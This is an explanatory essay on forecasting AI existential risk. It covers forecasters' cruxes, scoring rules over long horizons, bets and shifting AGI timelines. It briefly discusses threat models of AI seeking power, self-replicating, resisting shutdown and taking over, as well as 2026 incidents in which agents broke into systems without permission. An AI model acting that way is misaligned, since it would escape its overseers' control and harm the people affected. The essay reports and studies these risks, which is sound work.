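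The halving question had no value to the median skeptic and was the most divisive in the study. For the median pair, it would increase the disagreement by about 10%. Riley's estimate would fall from 30% to 15% if the researchers relaxed and rise to about 34% if they didn't. The estimate of Claire, the skeptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not relax, so the gap would most likely widen.

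Apart from this interest in trusted colleagues, the two groups' lists of top questions have nothing in common. Skeptics asked about:

- whether a panel of top superforecasters would come to think it over 90% likely that a technology able to kill everyone will exist by 2100;
- whether an AI would swing a democratic election on its own initiative;
- whether a developer would shut down an expensive model for seeking power;
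- whether the US and China would join an international AI safety body that alignment organizations respect.

Most of these follow from the skeptics' main objections, which were that killing every human is very hard and that nobody has shown that AI seeks power. A demonstration that AI could kill everyone, or that it seeks power, would shift the skeptics' views.

Concerned forecasters asked whether two superpowers would be at war for at least a year. If that happened, their median risk estimate would rise from 25% to 40%. They also asked whether someone would find a solution to alignment that works in principle and satisfies most people who have thought carefully about it. Both they and the skeptics gave this a 5% chance. If it happened, the concerned forecasters' median would fall to 2% and the skeptics' would not change, so spending money on alignment theory might reassure only the concerned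 side.

The METR question is unusual because it was valuable to both sides. It was among the most valuable questions for the concerned group, and it ranked second for the skeptics when value is measured as a share of the possible maximum.

### Popular topics that turned out to matter little

The answers to six of the questions would not change the median member's view in either group at all. One question was whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Participants remembered growth like that in the late 1990s, and many saw no clear link to extinction. Another was whether AI would write published review articles and best-selling phone apps by itself. A third was whether Democrats and Republicans would split over AI as they have over the environment.

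The two groups' forecasts differed most on whether the US government would require developers to test AI systems before release. The median forecast was 80% among the concerned and 10% among the skeptics. One of these forecasts will look badly wrong in 2030, but neither group expects to learn anything about the danger from the result.

Some questions failed because of how FRI phrased them. Both sides thought it important whether AI systems with very different goals would all end up seeking resources and self-preservation (instrumental convergence). But FRI's question was whether there would be four peer-reviewed examples by 2030. Ume thought such papers would be easy to produce, and Gus, a skeptic, had already reviewed one. People who already expect such papers would learn little from their publication, even if they consider the subject decisive.

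The most informative question for the concerned group was a long-range one, whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was 43%, the skeptics' was 2%, and the two groups' ranges didn't overlap. Yet of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. If the growth happened, Vincent would put the probability of catastrophe at 60%, because AI that useful would also be powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella would put it at 1%, because the question counted only production under human control, so a yes would mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems. For the dispute about risk, working out what explosive growth would imply about the chance of catastrophe matters more than predicting whether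 it will happen, which economists and AI researchers already argue about a great deal.

### The agreement over a thousand years

The survey that found the two groups closer over a thousand years was a participant's idea. Besides extinction and a halving of the population, its bad outcomes included a world where people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10. (In 2023 the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.)

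| When AI causes at least one of these | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to nearly 40%, but that total is only rough, because each figure is the median of a different set of answers and medians needn't sum to the overall median. Even so, the concerned group clearly thinks humanity will probably be safe if it gets through this century, while the skeptics expect most of the danger to come later.

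The two groups agree less than their similar totals suggest. The concerned group's median probability that an AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the skeptics' was 0.02%. The skeptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that people will misuse AI to make life miserable, for example through a surveillance state. They also gave a 20% chance, against the concerned group's 4%, that someone will develop powerful AI this century but that high costs or a collective decision will keep it from wide use. Two people's totals can match even if one fears extinction in 2045 and the other fears a surveillance state in 2300.

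### How far to trust the numbers

With eleven people in each group, the rankings could easily have come out differently. When FRI tested this by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven from its own participants, the concerned group's top questions stayed near the top. Among the skeptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each other question in about three quarters of the draws, but the order of most other questions was largely noise. The 121 pairs do little to reduce this uncertainty, since they all come from the same 22 people.

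FRI chose these people because they disagreed, so 20% and 0.12% do not represent the views of experts and superforecasters in general. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The concerned participants also came mostly through one funder's contacts. A different group of concerned researchers might have had different cruxes and estimates.

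FRI asked about the two escalating AI disasters twice, once with about ten minutes for each answer and once with about an hour. In the quick version, the disasters would have raised the concerned group's median to 37%. In the longer version, the median was 17%, below where the group had started, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The group's probability of a yes on the METR question also fell, from 40% in the quick version to 25% in the longer one, though FRI had also changed the wording slightly.

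The definition of catastrophe also caused trouble. It excludes a world that AI rules permanently if several million people are still alive and the economy works. One concerned participant moved from 65% to 55% after deciding that AI might take over without killing everyone, which is not a much more optimistic view. A skeptic raised an estimate after noticing that economic collapse counted, then lowered it after working out that a collapse that severe would mean at least 85% of people had died. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary wrote that they shared the concerned group's general outlook but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome. They also couldn't tell whether humans who willingly follow good AI advisers would count as "displaced" by AI.

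Conditional forecasts are also ambiguous. Suppose Congress passes strict AI laws by 2030. The laws might reduce the danger, but their passing might also mean something alarming had happened first. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants took such signals into account, so a forecaster whose risk estimate is higher if the laws pass doesn't necessarily think the laws are harmful.

People may also misjudge how they will react to events. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would barely affect their estimates, but several lowered their estimates substantially that same spring because politicians had started paying attention. If they underestimated their reactions to other events too, the cruxes may be stronger than the study found.

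The study's biggest gap is that FRI asked about each event separately and never asked what people would think if several happened together. If models can copy themselves, they can probably also write better AI, so the second discovery would add less than its own score suggests. Nobody can therefore add the 5% from one question to the 3% from another. By 2030 people will know the answers to more than thirty questions, and the total effect could be several times that of the best one or hardly larger. The figure of about 5% is for the best single question FRI found, and the study can't be used to work out a figure for the whole decade.

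### Where the METR question stands in late 2026

One of the 33 short questions, whether AI would solve a famous mathematics problem, has effectively been answered. The fluid-flow proof of September 2026 clearly counts, since FRI required only that prompts to an AI system produce the key pieces of the solution. In 2023 the question was mildly divisive, and FRI's median pair expected it to widen their disagreement by less than 2%.

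The METR question has four years left. Tests that evaluators published in 2025 suggested the answer would be no. In *RepliBench* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute found that leading models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread by themselves, but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies of themselves running. That August, METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by replicating outside human control. Both results come from models much weaker than those of late 2026.

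The break-ins of 2026 are newer evidence, mainly about the second ability, acquiring resources. Agents that take over a wiki and enter another company's systems have obtained something useful without permission. This doesn't show that a model could install a copy of itself there or survive a determined effort to switch it off. Two concerned participants predicted in 2023 that resisting shutdown would be the hardest of the three abilities. One of them, Zoe, argued that copies running on cloud computers would leave too many traces to stay hidden. That argument looks weaker if, as Pueyo says, OpenAI and Hugging Face both took days to notice July's attack.

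A yes also requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities, so a string of accidents alone would not be enough. On this evidence the question is still open, but a yes looks more likely than when the 2025 tests came out.

That would increase the disagreement between Blake and Yael. Suppose the events of 2026 have led both to put the chance of a yes at 50% (an invented figure). If they still stand by their conditional forecasts from 2023, Yael should now be at about 25% and Blake at 0.21%, which widens the gap from 22.7 points to 24.7.

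## How does the forecast horizon change what a score can show?

The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and 0.12%. Their forecast horizon, the time between a forecast and its resolution, was 77 years. Unless a catastrophe comes first, neither group can get a final score before 2100. But anyone can work out what an interim score would look like in 2030, after seven years.

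The simplest assumption is that each side expects the same risk every year. If the annual risk is f, the chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

The cumulative probability P reaches 20% in 77 years if the annual probability f is constant at about 0.29%, and 0.12% if f is about 0.0016%.

| | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Catastrophe in any one year | 0.29% | 0.0016% |
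| Catastrophe by 2030 | 2.0% | 0.011% |
| Brier score in 2030 if nothing has happened | 0.0004 | 0.00000001 |
| Logarithmic score in 2030 if nothing has happened | 0.020 | 0.0001 |

The concerned side is 98% sure that humanity will reach 2030 without a catastrophe, and the other side is 99.99% sure. Seven years without a catastrophe therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 0.98 for the concerned side relative to the other. A reader who began by giving each side a 50% chance of being right should end by giving the concerned side 49.5%.

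The skeptics would be slightly ahead on both scores. Someone who forecasts a 78% chance of rain instead of 80% before a rainy day loses about 20 times as much on the Brier score as the concerned forecaster loses here. The logarithmic gap of 0.02 looks larger, but it is just the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and so gives the same information.

The skeptics are also almost certain to be ahead in 2030. Even if the true risk is exactly 0.29% a year, there is a 98% chance that the event will not have happened by then and the concerned forecaster will have the worse score.

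Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe has an 80% probability on the concerned forecast and 99.88% on the skeptical one, so it would only lower a reader's confidence in the concerned side from 50% to 44%. At these annual rates, it would take about 800 years without a catastrophe to favor the skeptics by 10 to 1. A catastrophe before 2100 would favor the concerned side by 167 to 1, but there might be no survivors to score the forecasts.

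### If the danger comes early

Concerned forecasters probably don't spread their 20% evenly over time. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045, so they presumably place much of the 20% in the 2040s. Other people expect the danger within a few years. The table below keeps the total at 20% and changes only the timing.

| When the 20% falls | Catastrophe by 2030 | Brier score if quiet | Logarithmic score if quiet | Likelihood ratio against the skeptic | Risk left for 2030–2100 |
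|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All after 2030 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 20% |
| Evenly to 2100 | 2.0% | 0.0004 | 0.020 | 0.98 | 18% |
| Half before 2030 | 10% | 0.010 | 0.105 | 0.90 | 11% |
| All before 2030 | 20% | 0.040 | 0.223 | 0.80 | 0% |

If no catastrophe occurs by 2030, a forecaster who expected no danger until later would get a perfect score that year, slightly better than the skeptic, who had allowed for a 0.011% risk. A forecaster who placed a 20% risk entirely before 2030 would have a Brier score 100 times worse than one who spread the same risk evenly over the century. An interim score therefore depends much more on when people expect the danger than on how much risk they assign to the whole century.

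If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, a person who put the whole risk before then would probably move the date, even though their forecast implies that they should stop worrying. Moving it can be reasonable if they have learned that AI is improving more slowly than they thought, but the new forecast is scored separately and the old one still counts.

### Why long-range forecasts seldom get a score

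A weather forecaster can collect hundreds of results in a year, while someone who forecasts to 2100 may not live to see one. Asking the same person fifty questions about 2100 provides fewer than fifty independent tests, because a single event could decide many of them. If AI took over the world in 2060, that would probably also settle the questions about population, economic growth and war.

People also have little reason to try hard on a forecast when nobody will check it. In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. His review for Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, found that many forecasting exercises had no concrete plan for checking the answers. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent exercises ever went back to check.

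A question can lose its meaning before its forecast can be scored. In 1964, forecasters predicted that between 1971 and 1991 people would be using a central data storage facility "with wide access". That could have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. Another 1964 forecast was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is hard to say whether a chess computer would have qualified.

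Precise wording doesn't always make a forecast easy to check. One forecast from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. When researchers tried to check it, they found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. FRI's definition of existential catastrophe, which includes annual output below $1 trillion, could be similarly hard to check if nobody in 2100 measures output in anything like today's dollars.

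One remedy is to name judges. The organizers of a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about a disputed kind of nuclear reaction appointed two people to decide whether the evidence was convincing, and three physicists to decide if those two disagreed. Forecasters then have to predict the judges' opinions as well as the event. This can work for questions that resolve within a few years, but a question about 2100 may need judges who have not been born yet.

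Bets in prediction markets also tie up money. Suppose a contract costs 80 cents and pays $1 in 2100 if there has been no existential catastrophe. A skeptic who is certain of winning would expect to earn 25% over 74 years, or about 0.3% a year. Almost any savings account pays more, so the skeptic has little reason to buy, and the price can stay at 80 cents, which looks like a 20% risk, even if every trader thinks the risk is tiny. A concerned trader has even less reason to buy the opposite contract, since extinction would leave no time to collect.

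Scoring rules that normally reward honest forecasts also fail to do so for extinction. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 20%. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.16 if she reports 20% and 0.20 if she reports zero, so she does better by reporting what she believes. But those averages include the 20% chance that extinction happens. If only survivors can score forecasts, reporting 20% always gets 0.04 and reporting zero always gets a perfect 0, so the rule rewards her for denying any risk.

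### How accurate have long-range forecasts been?

Muehlhauser's main finding was that we can learn very little from the historical record. Many forecasts were too vague to grade, and few came with probabilities, so nobody can tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time had claimed 50% confidence or 90%. There was also usually no simple forecasting method to compare them with, which matters because someone who predicts that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years will be right without being skillful. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published the review, commissioned a further study to fill the gap, but Muehlhauser advised readers not to draw major conclusions from that study.

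Muehlhauser reports unpublished tournament results from the Good Judgment Project, the research program that identified the first superforecasters. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at picking the more likely side. Superforecasters did much better, and were roughly as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thought this was compatible with a fairly slow decline in accuracy over longer periods. It may be, but the results cover only about one year, so they are weak evidence about forecasts over ten years and even weaker evidence about forecasts over 77.

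Better evidence comes from forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, when he asked specialists and well-educated generalists what would happen over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, after the last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. One set of questions was about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test explosion, and the other was about which countries' borders would change. The table gives average Brier scores, with a benchmark that assigns every country the rate at which such events really occurred, which no forecaster could have known at the time.

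| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: benchmark | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: benchmark | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Accuracy fell with time in both subjects, but the nuclear specialists were still much more accurate than the generalists after 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that went nuclear within that period and 9% to those that didn't. The generalists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over anyone else.

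This is limited evidence that some people can see 25 years ahead on some subjects. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. All the nuclear successes concerned India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they concede that the questions were easy and the period calm.

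They suggest that the nuclear specialists did better because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas no comparable science explains when borders move. Concerned forecasters might say that AI risk resembles the bomb, since they have theories about how training works. Skeptics can reply that those theories have nothing like the track record of nuclear physics. The nuclear specialists could also compare countries that already had weapons programs with countries that had none, but AI forecasters have no past AI catastrophes to use in a similar comparison.

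The study contains a closer parallel. In 1997 Tetlock also asked about nuclear war, which had not happened since 1945. The nuclear specialists gave it an average chance of 11% within 25 years and the others gave it 18%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then recalculated the scores as if a war had broken out before 2007:

| Nuclear war forecasts, 10 and 25 years combined | Specialists | Others |
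|---|---|---|
| Brier score, no war | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Brier score, war before 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Logarithmic score, no war | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Logarithmic score, war before 2007 | 3.21 | 2.63 |

A single war would have reversed the ranking, and we can't tell from the lack of one how dangerous those years were. If the true risk had been 5% a year, there would still have been a 28% chance of 25 years without a war. The specialists' better record also doesn't help us choose between the two groups' forecasts for the rest of the century, because they gave nearly the same probability of a nuclear war within 100 years (40% and 42%).

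Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for extreme risks because it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. That is sensible for a nuclear war that leaves survivors, but after human extinction no one would be left to score the forecasts.

The study also gives a reason to be cautious about the 2030 calculation. People who gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years mostly raised that figure by less for 10 and 25 years than a constant annual risk implies. A forecaster who says 20% for 2100 might therefore give a figure quite different from 2% if asked directly about 2030. Researchers who want an interim score need to ask about both dates.

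### Scoring forecasters against each other

Ezra Karger of FRI helped devise a way to reward long-range forecasters within weeks, described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021). An organizer recruits two groups of skilled forecasters, keeps them apart, and rewards each person for accurately predicting the other group's median forecast. Since both groups have the same public evidence and the same reason to work hard, a forecaster's best prediction of the other group's median should usually be their own honest answer to the question.

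Suppose the question is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Dana starts at 10%, spends a day reading and comes down to 4%. Careful people in the other group will probably find the same material, so Dana answers 4%. Omar doesn't bother to read anything and answers 10%. The other group's median turns out to be 3%. With squared error as the score, and lower numbers better:

- Dana gets (0.04 − 0.03)² = 0.0001.
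- Omar gets (0.10 − 0.03)² = 0.0049.

Dana's work has paid off more than 70 years before the question resolves.

Suppose both groups have overlooked a serious danger, but Lee has noticed it, and anyone who understood it would forecast 20%. An honest answer would give Lee a score of (0.20 − 0.03)² = 0.0289, about six times worse than Omar's lazy guess. Lee would score better by answering 3% and not mentioning the danger. Reciprocal scoring can thus reward people for repeating a shared error and penalize the person who could correct it.

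Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that resolved, and found that forecasters scored with it were about as accurate as those scored with an ordinary proper scoring rule. This suggests that the method motivates forecasters to make an effort. The result can't show that the method works when whole groups are wrong in the same direction, which is the main worry about a danger without precedent.

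In the dispute over AI, the best-scoring answer also depends on who is in the group being predicted. FRI's 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for some of its long-range questions. Going by the tournament's medians for extinction from AI by 2100, someone predicting the AI experts should answer 3%, and someone predicting the superforecasters should answer 0.38%. Both could get perfect scores. The method can show how well each side understands the other, but an organizer who wants to know which side is right has to choose a reference group first, and that choice is most of what the two sides disagree about.

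Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) applied a related idea to betting in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier predictions and make their own. After each prediction, the market has some chance of closing. When it closes, most traders receive a payment based on how close they came to the final prediction, while the last few get a fixed fee. The final trader has seen every other prediction and also has some private information, so the final prediction should be the best available substitute for the truth.

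If the final prediction is 5%, a trader who said 6% gets a penalty of 0.199 under the paper's formula, and one who said 10% gets 0.215. The formula averages the two possible logarithmic scores, giving a catastrophe a weight of 5% and its absence a weight of 95%. Because the ending is random, nobody knows whose prediction will be final, so early traders can't simply try to match a particular person's prediction.

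The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about how traders' information is related, honesty is very nearly the best strategy for a trader who believes the others are honest. Real traders might instead converge on a popular forecast and be rewarded for repeating it. If they have all read the same mistaken article, the final trader's forecast may repeat the mistake too.

### Betting on the end of the world

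A bet avoids shared error if it pays according to what really happens. Extinction makes payment difficult, but a simple solution is to pay the worried person first.

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI not aligned with human interests has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Under the terms, the world has not ended if biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth. If Yudkowsky is right, he will have had the use of the $100 without repaying it.

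The bet is also a loan, so its terms don't imply 50% odds of doom. The debt doubles in 13 years, which is about 5.5% interest a year above inflation. Someone who could borrow elsewhere at 2% above inflation should take Yudkowsky's side only if they put the chance of doom by 2030 above 35%. Someone whose bank charges 5% above inflation should take it at anything above 6%. We therefore can't infer much about what Yudkowsky believed without knowing the interest rate at which he could borrow.

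Caplan earns a decent but not high return on money he can't use for 13 years. He also has to trust that Yudkowsky will be alive, solvent and willing to pay in 2030. A $200 debt between two well-known people is fairly safe because both have reputations to protect. A $1 million bet that runs to 2100 would need collateral, and a worried person who has to set aside $2 million as security gains nothing from receiving $1 million now.

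The result will also be less informative than the bet's dramatic terms suggest. The bet doesn't cover the 2040s, so Caplan could win in 2030 with most of the danger still ahead. His win would be strong evidence only against the forecasts of people who had expected the world to end before then.

### Shorter timelines bring the test closer

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that many experts spent 2025 moving their expected dates for human-level AI later, then moved them earlier within a couple of months after coding agents improved at the end of the year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) followed the same pattern. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

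A larger shift came in the autumn. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that their dates had moved only slightly earlier. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November. Their clear forecast had scored badly in under three months.

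In the November update, all of them thought that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, depending on the author. If 2028 begins without it, the likelihood ratio between the most and least confident authors will be 0.35 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.54. One year would then distinguish between two colleagues on the same team far better than seven years would distinguish between the concerned and skeptical forecasters of 2023. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of the AI researcher arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that people who discuss timelines are often predicting different events, such as a new capability, a takeover or everyone's death.

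Paul Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in 2027 at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). According to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026), his figure rises to nearly 50% over three years if AI companies don't take proactive steps. If his forecast is compared with that of a skeptic who sees almost no danger, a quiet 2027 would have a likelihood ratio of 0.90. On the logarithmic scale, that is about five times as much evidence as the seven quiet years in the opening calculation. Three quiet years in which the companies took no such steps would have a ratio of about 0.50.

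According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano also sees a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Together with the 10%, this suggests he thinks such a system would take over roughly three times in ten, although the two figures may rest on different conditions. If the system arrives and doesn't take over, people will have evidence from above the threshold where the two sides' predictions are supposed to diverge.

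Most of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If companies or governments do, AI's late arrival will be little evidence of who was right. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reports that a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, saw a 19% chance that deliberate pacing would delay by a year or more the arrival of AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

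Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of Mechanize now disagree about a forecast that can be checked in 2029. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. The result will favor Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to 1 if this happens and Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1 if it doesn't. Their predictions for 2027 are less useful for testing who is right. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry at about human speed, but the superintelligence Kokotajlo expects could presumably do both. They also disagree about whether the niceness of today's models is much evidence of the way far more powerful ones would treat people. Checking in 2029 will help resolve that only if the more powerful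 models exist by then.

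## Does accuracy on near-term questions show whom to trust about long-term risk?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but the people who make such forecasts also answer near-term questions. If the most accurate forecasters on near-term questions also tended to agree about the risk of extinction, an outsider would have a reason to side with them. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) set up its 2022 tournament, the XPT, partly to look for a link between near-term accuracy and views on long-term risk.

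### The 2022 tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and other threats. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. FRI then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, let them argue again and asked for revised forecasts. FRI rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good written arguments. For questions about 2050 and 2100, it used reciprocal scoring.

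Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The table shows the median forecasts of extinction caused by AI, taken from a summary that Hadshar wrote with FRI. The tournament counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction.

| Extinction caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
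|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| By 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| By 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Survival until 2030 would hardly separate forecasts this low, so a useful comparison of the two groups has to come from other questions.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They were about AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve on four tests:

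| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on the AI benchmarks, the superforecasters by much more than the experts. If the four results were independent, they would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. They aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. If they amount to a single result, the ratio is between 2 and 4 to 1. That is decent evidence that the AI experts understood AI benchmarks better than the superforecasters did, but it is a much broader claim that they understand extinction risk better.

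The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

In both fields, the specialists expected faster change than the generalists did. Trusting the specialists over the generalists would have given better forecasts on AI and worse ones on hydrogen. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters didn't, or they may just have been enthusiastic about a technology that happened to advance quickly.

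Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts answering on their own subjects were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was not statistically significant, at 0.18 standard deviations, or about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile. Superforecasters and these experts both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

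Neither beat two very simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. When FRI took the median of everyone's forecasts, accuracy improved by roughly one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median forecast beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Such questions are a poor test of whether someone can foresee a departure from past trends.

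### What a correlation near zero can mean

FRI also checked whether the more accurate participants had different views about this century's risks. For every risk it examined, the correlation was close to zero and not statistically significant.

Superforecasters' records in this tournament were no better than the experts', which undermines the common argument that their 0.38% should count for more than the experts' 3% because they have the best records. The results undermine the opposite argument just as much, since anyone who cites the experts' success at forecasting AI benchmarks has to explain why the most accurate participants overall were no more worried than the rest.

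It doesn't follow that skill and views on risk are unrelated. Thirty-eight questions contain a lot of luck, and luck hides a correlation. The correlation one should expect to see is the true one multiplied by the square root of the share of variation in scores that comes from skill. Suppose more skillful people really do give lower estimates of AI risk, with a true correlation of −0.4, and a tenth of the variation in scores comes from skill. (Both numbers are invented.) The expected result is

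−0.4 × √0.1 ≈ −0.13

With 169 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.15 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so FRI would probably have missed this one. For the 29 AI experts who forecast extinction, the threshold is about 0.37.

The XPT's participants were also too similar in accuracy to show much about how accuracy relates to beliefs about AI risk. Nearly all of them had done far better than the public. An airline that compared its own pilots would likewise find little connection between eyesight and safe landings, because the medical exam had already excluded people with bad eyesight. A wider range of skill might show a relationship, but what people at the 3rd percentile of accuracy believe about AI would not help anyone choose between the experts and the superforecasters.

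The score also combines questions on different subjects. If expecting rapid change makes forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen, the two effects partly cancel. FRI would need to score AI separately, but only a few of the resolved questions were about AI.

Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme answers about the distant future but not about the near future. This is the largest problem with using near-term accuracy to decide whom to trust about long-term risk, because two people who give the same answers about 2024 get the same score, however much they disagree about 2100.

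A later survey that asked only about AI had a similar result. Near the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress in a survey run by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares those who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the benchmark questions, the first group's average score was −0.014 and the second's was 0.059, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2.

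The problem here was a lack of skeptics, since three quarters of these forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. They did well on benchmarks. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best AI scored 40.7%. This looks much better than the XPT's record. But they were forecasting one year ahead instead of up to three, and many had just seen a new OpenAI model raise the top score on the same test from 2% to about 25%. They might not have beaten the superforecasters if both groups had answered the same questions on the same day.

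### LEAP and the surprises of 2026

FRI's expert panel, LEAP, can provide that comparison. FRI asks LEAP's experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions about AI in monthly surveys planned to run for three years. The experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, senior technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, much longer than most opinion polls take.

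Events overtook several of the panel's forecasts within months:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (median expert, 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert, late 2025) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
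| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem | 60% by 2040 (median expert, 2025) | September 2026 |

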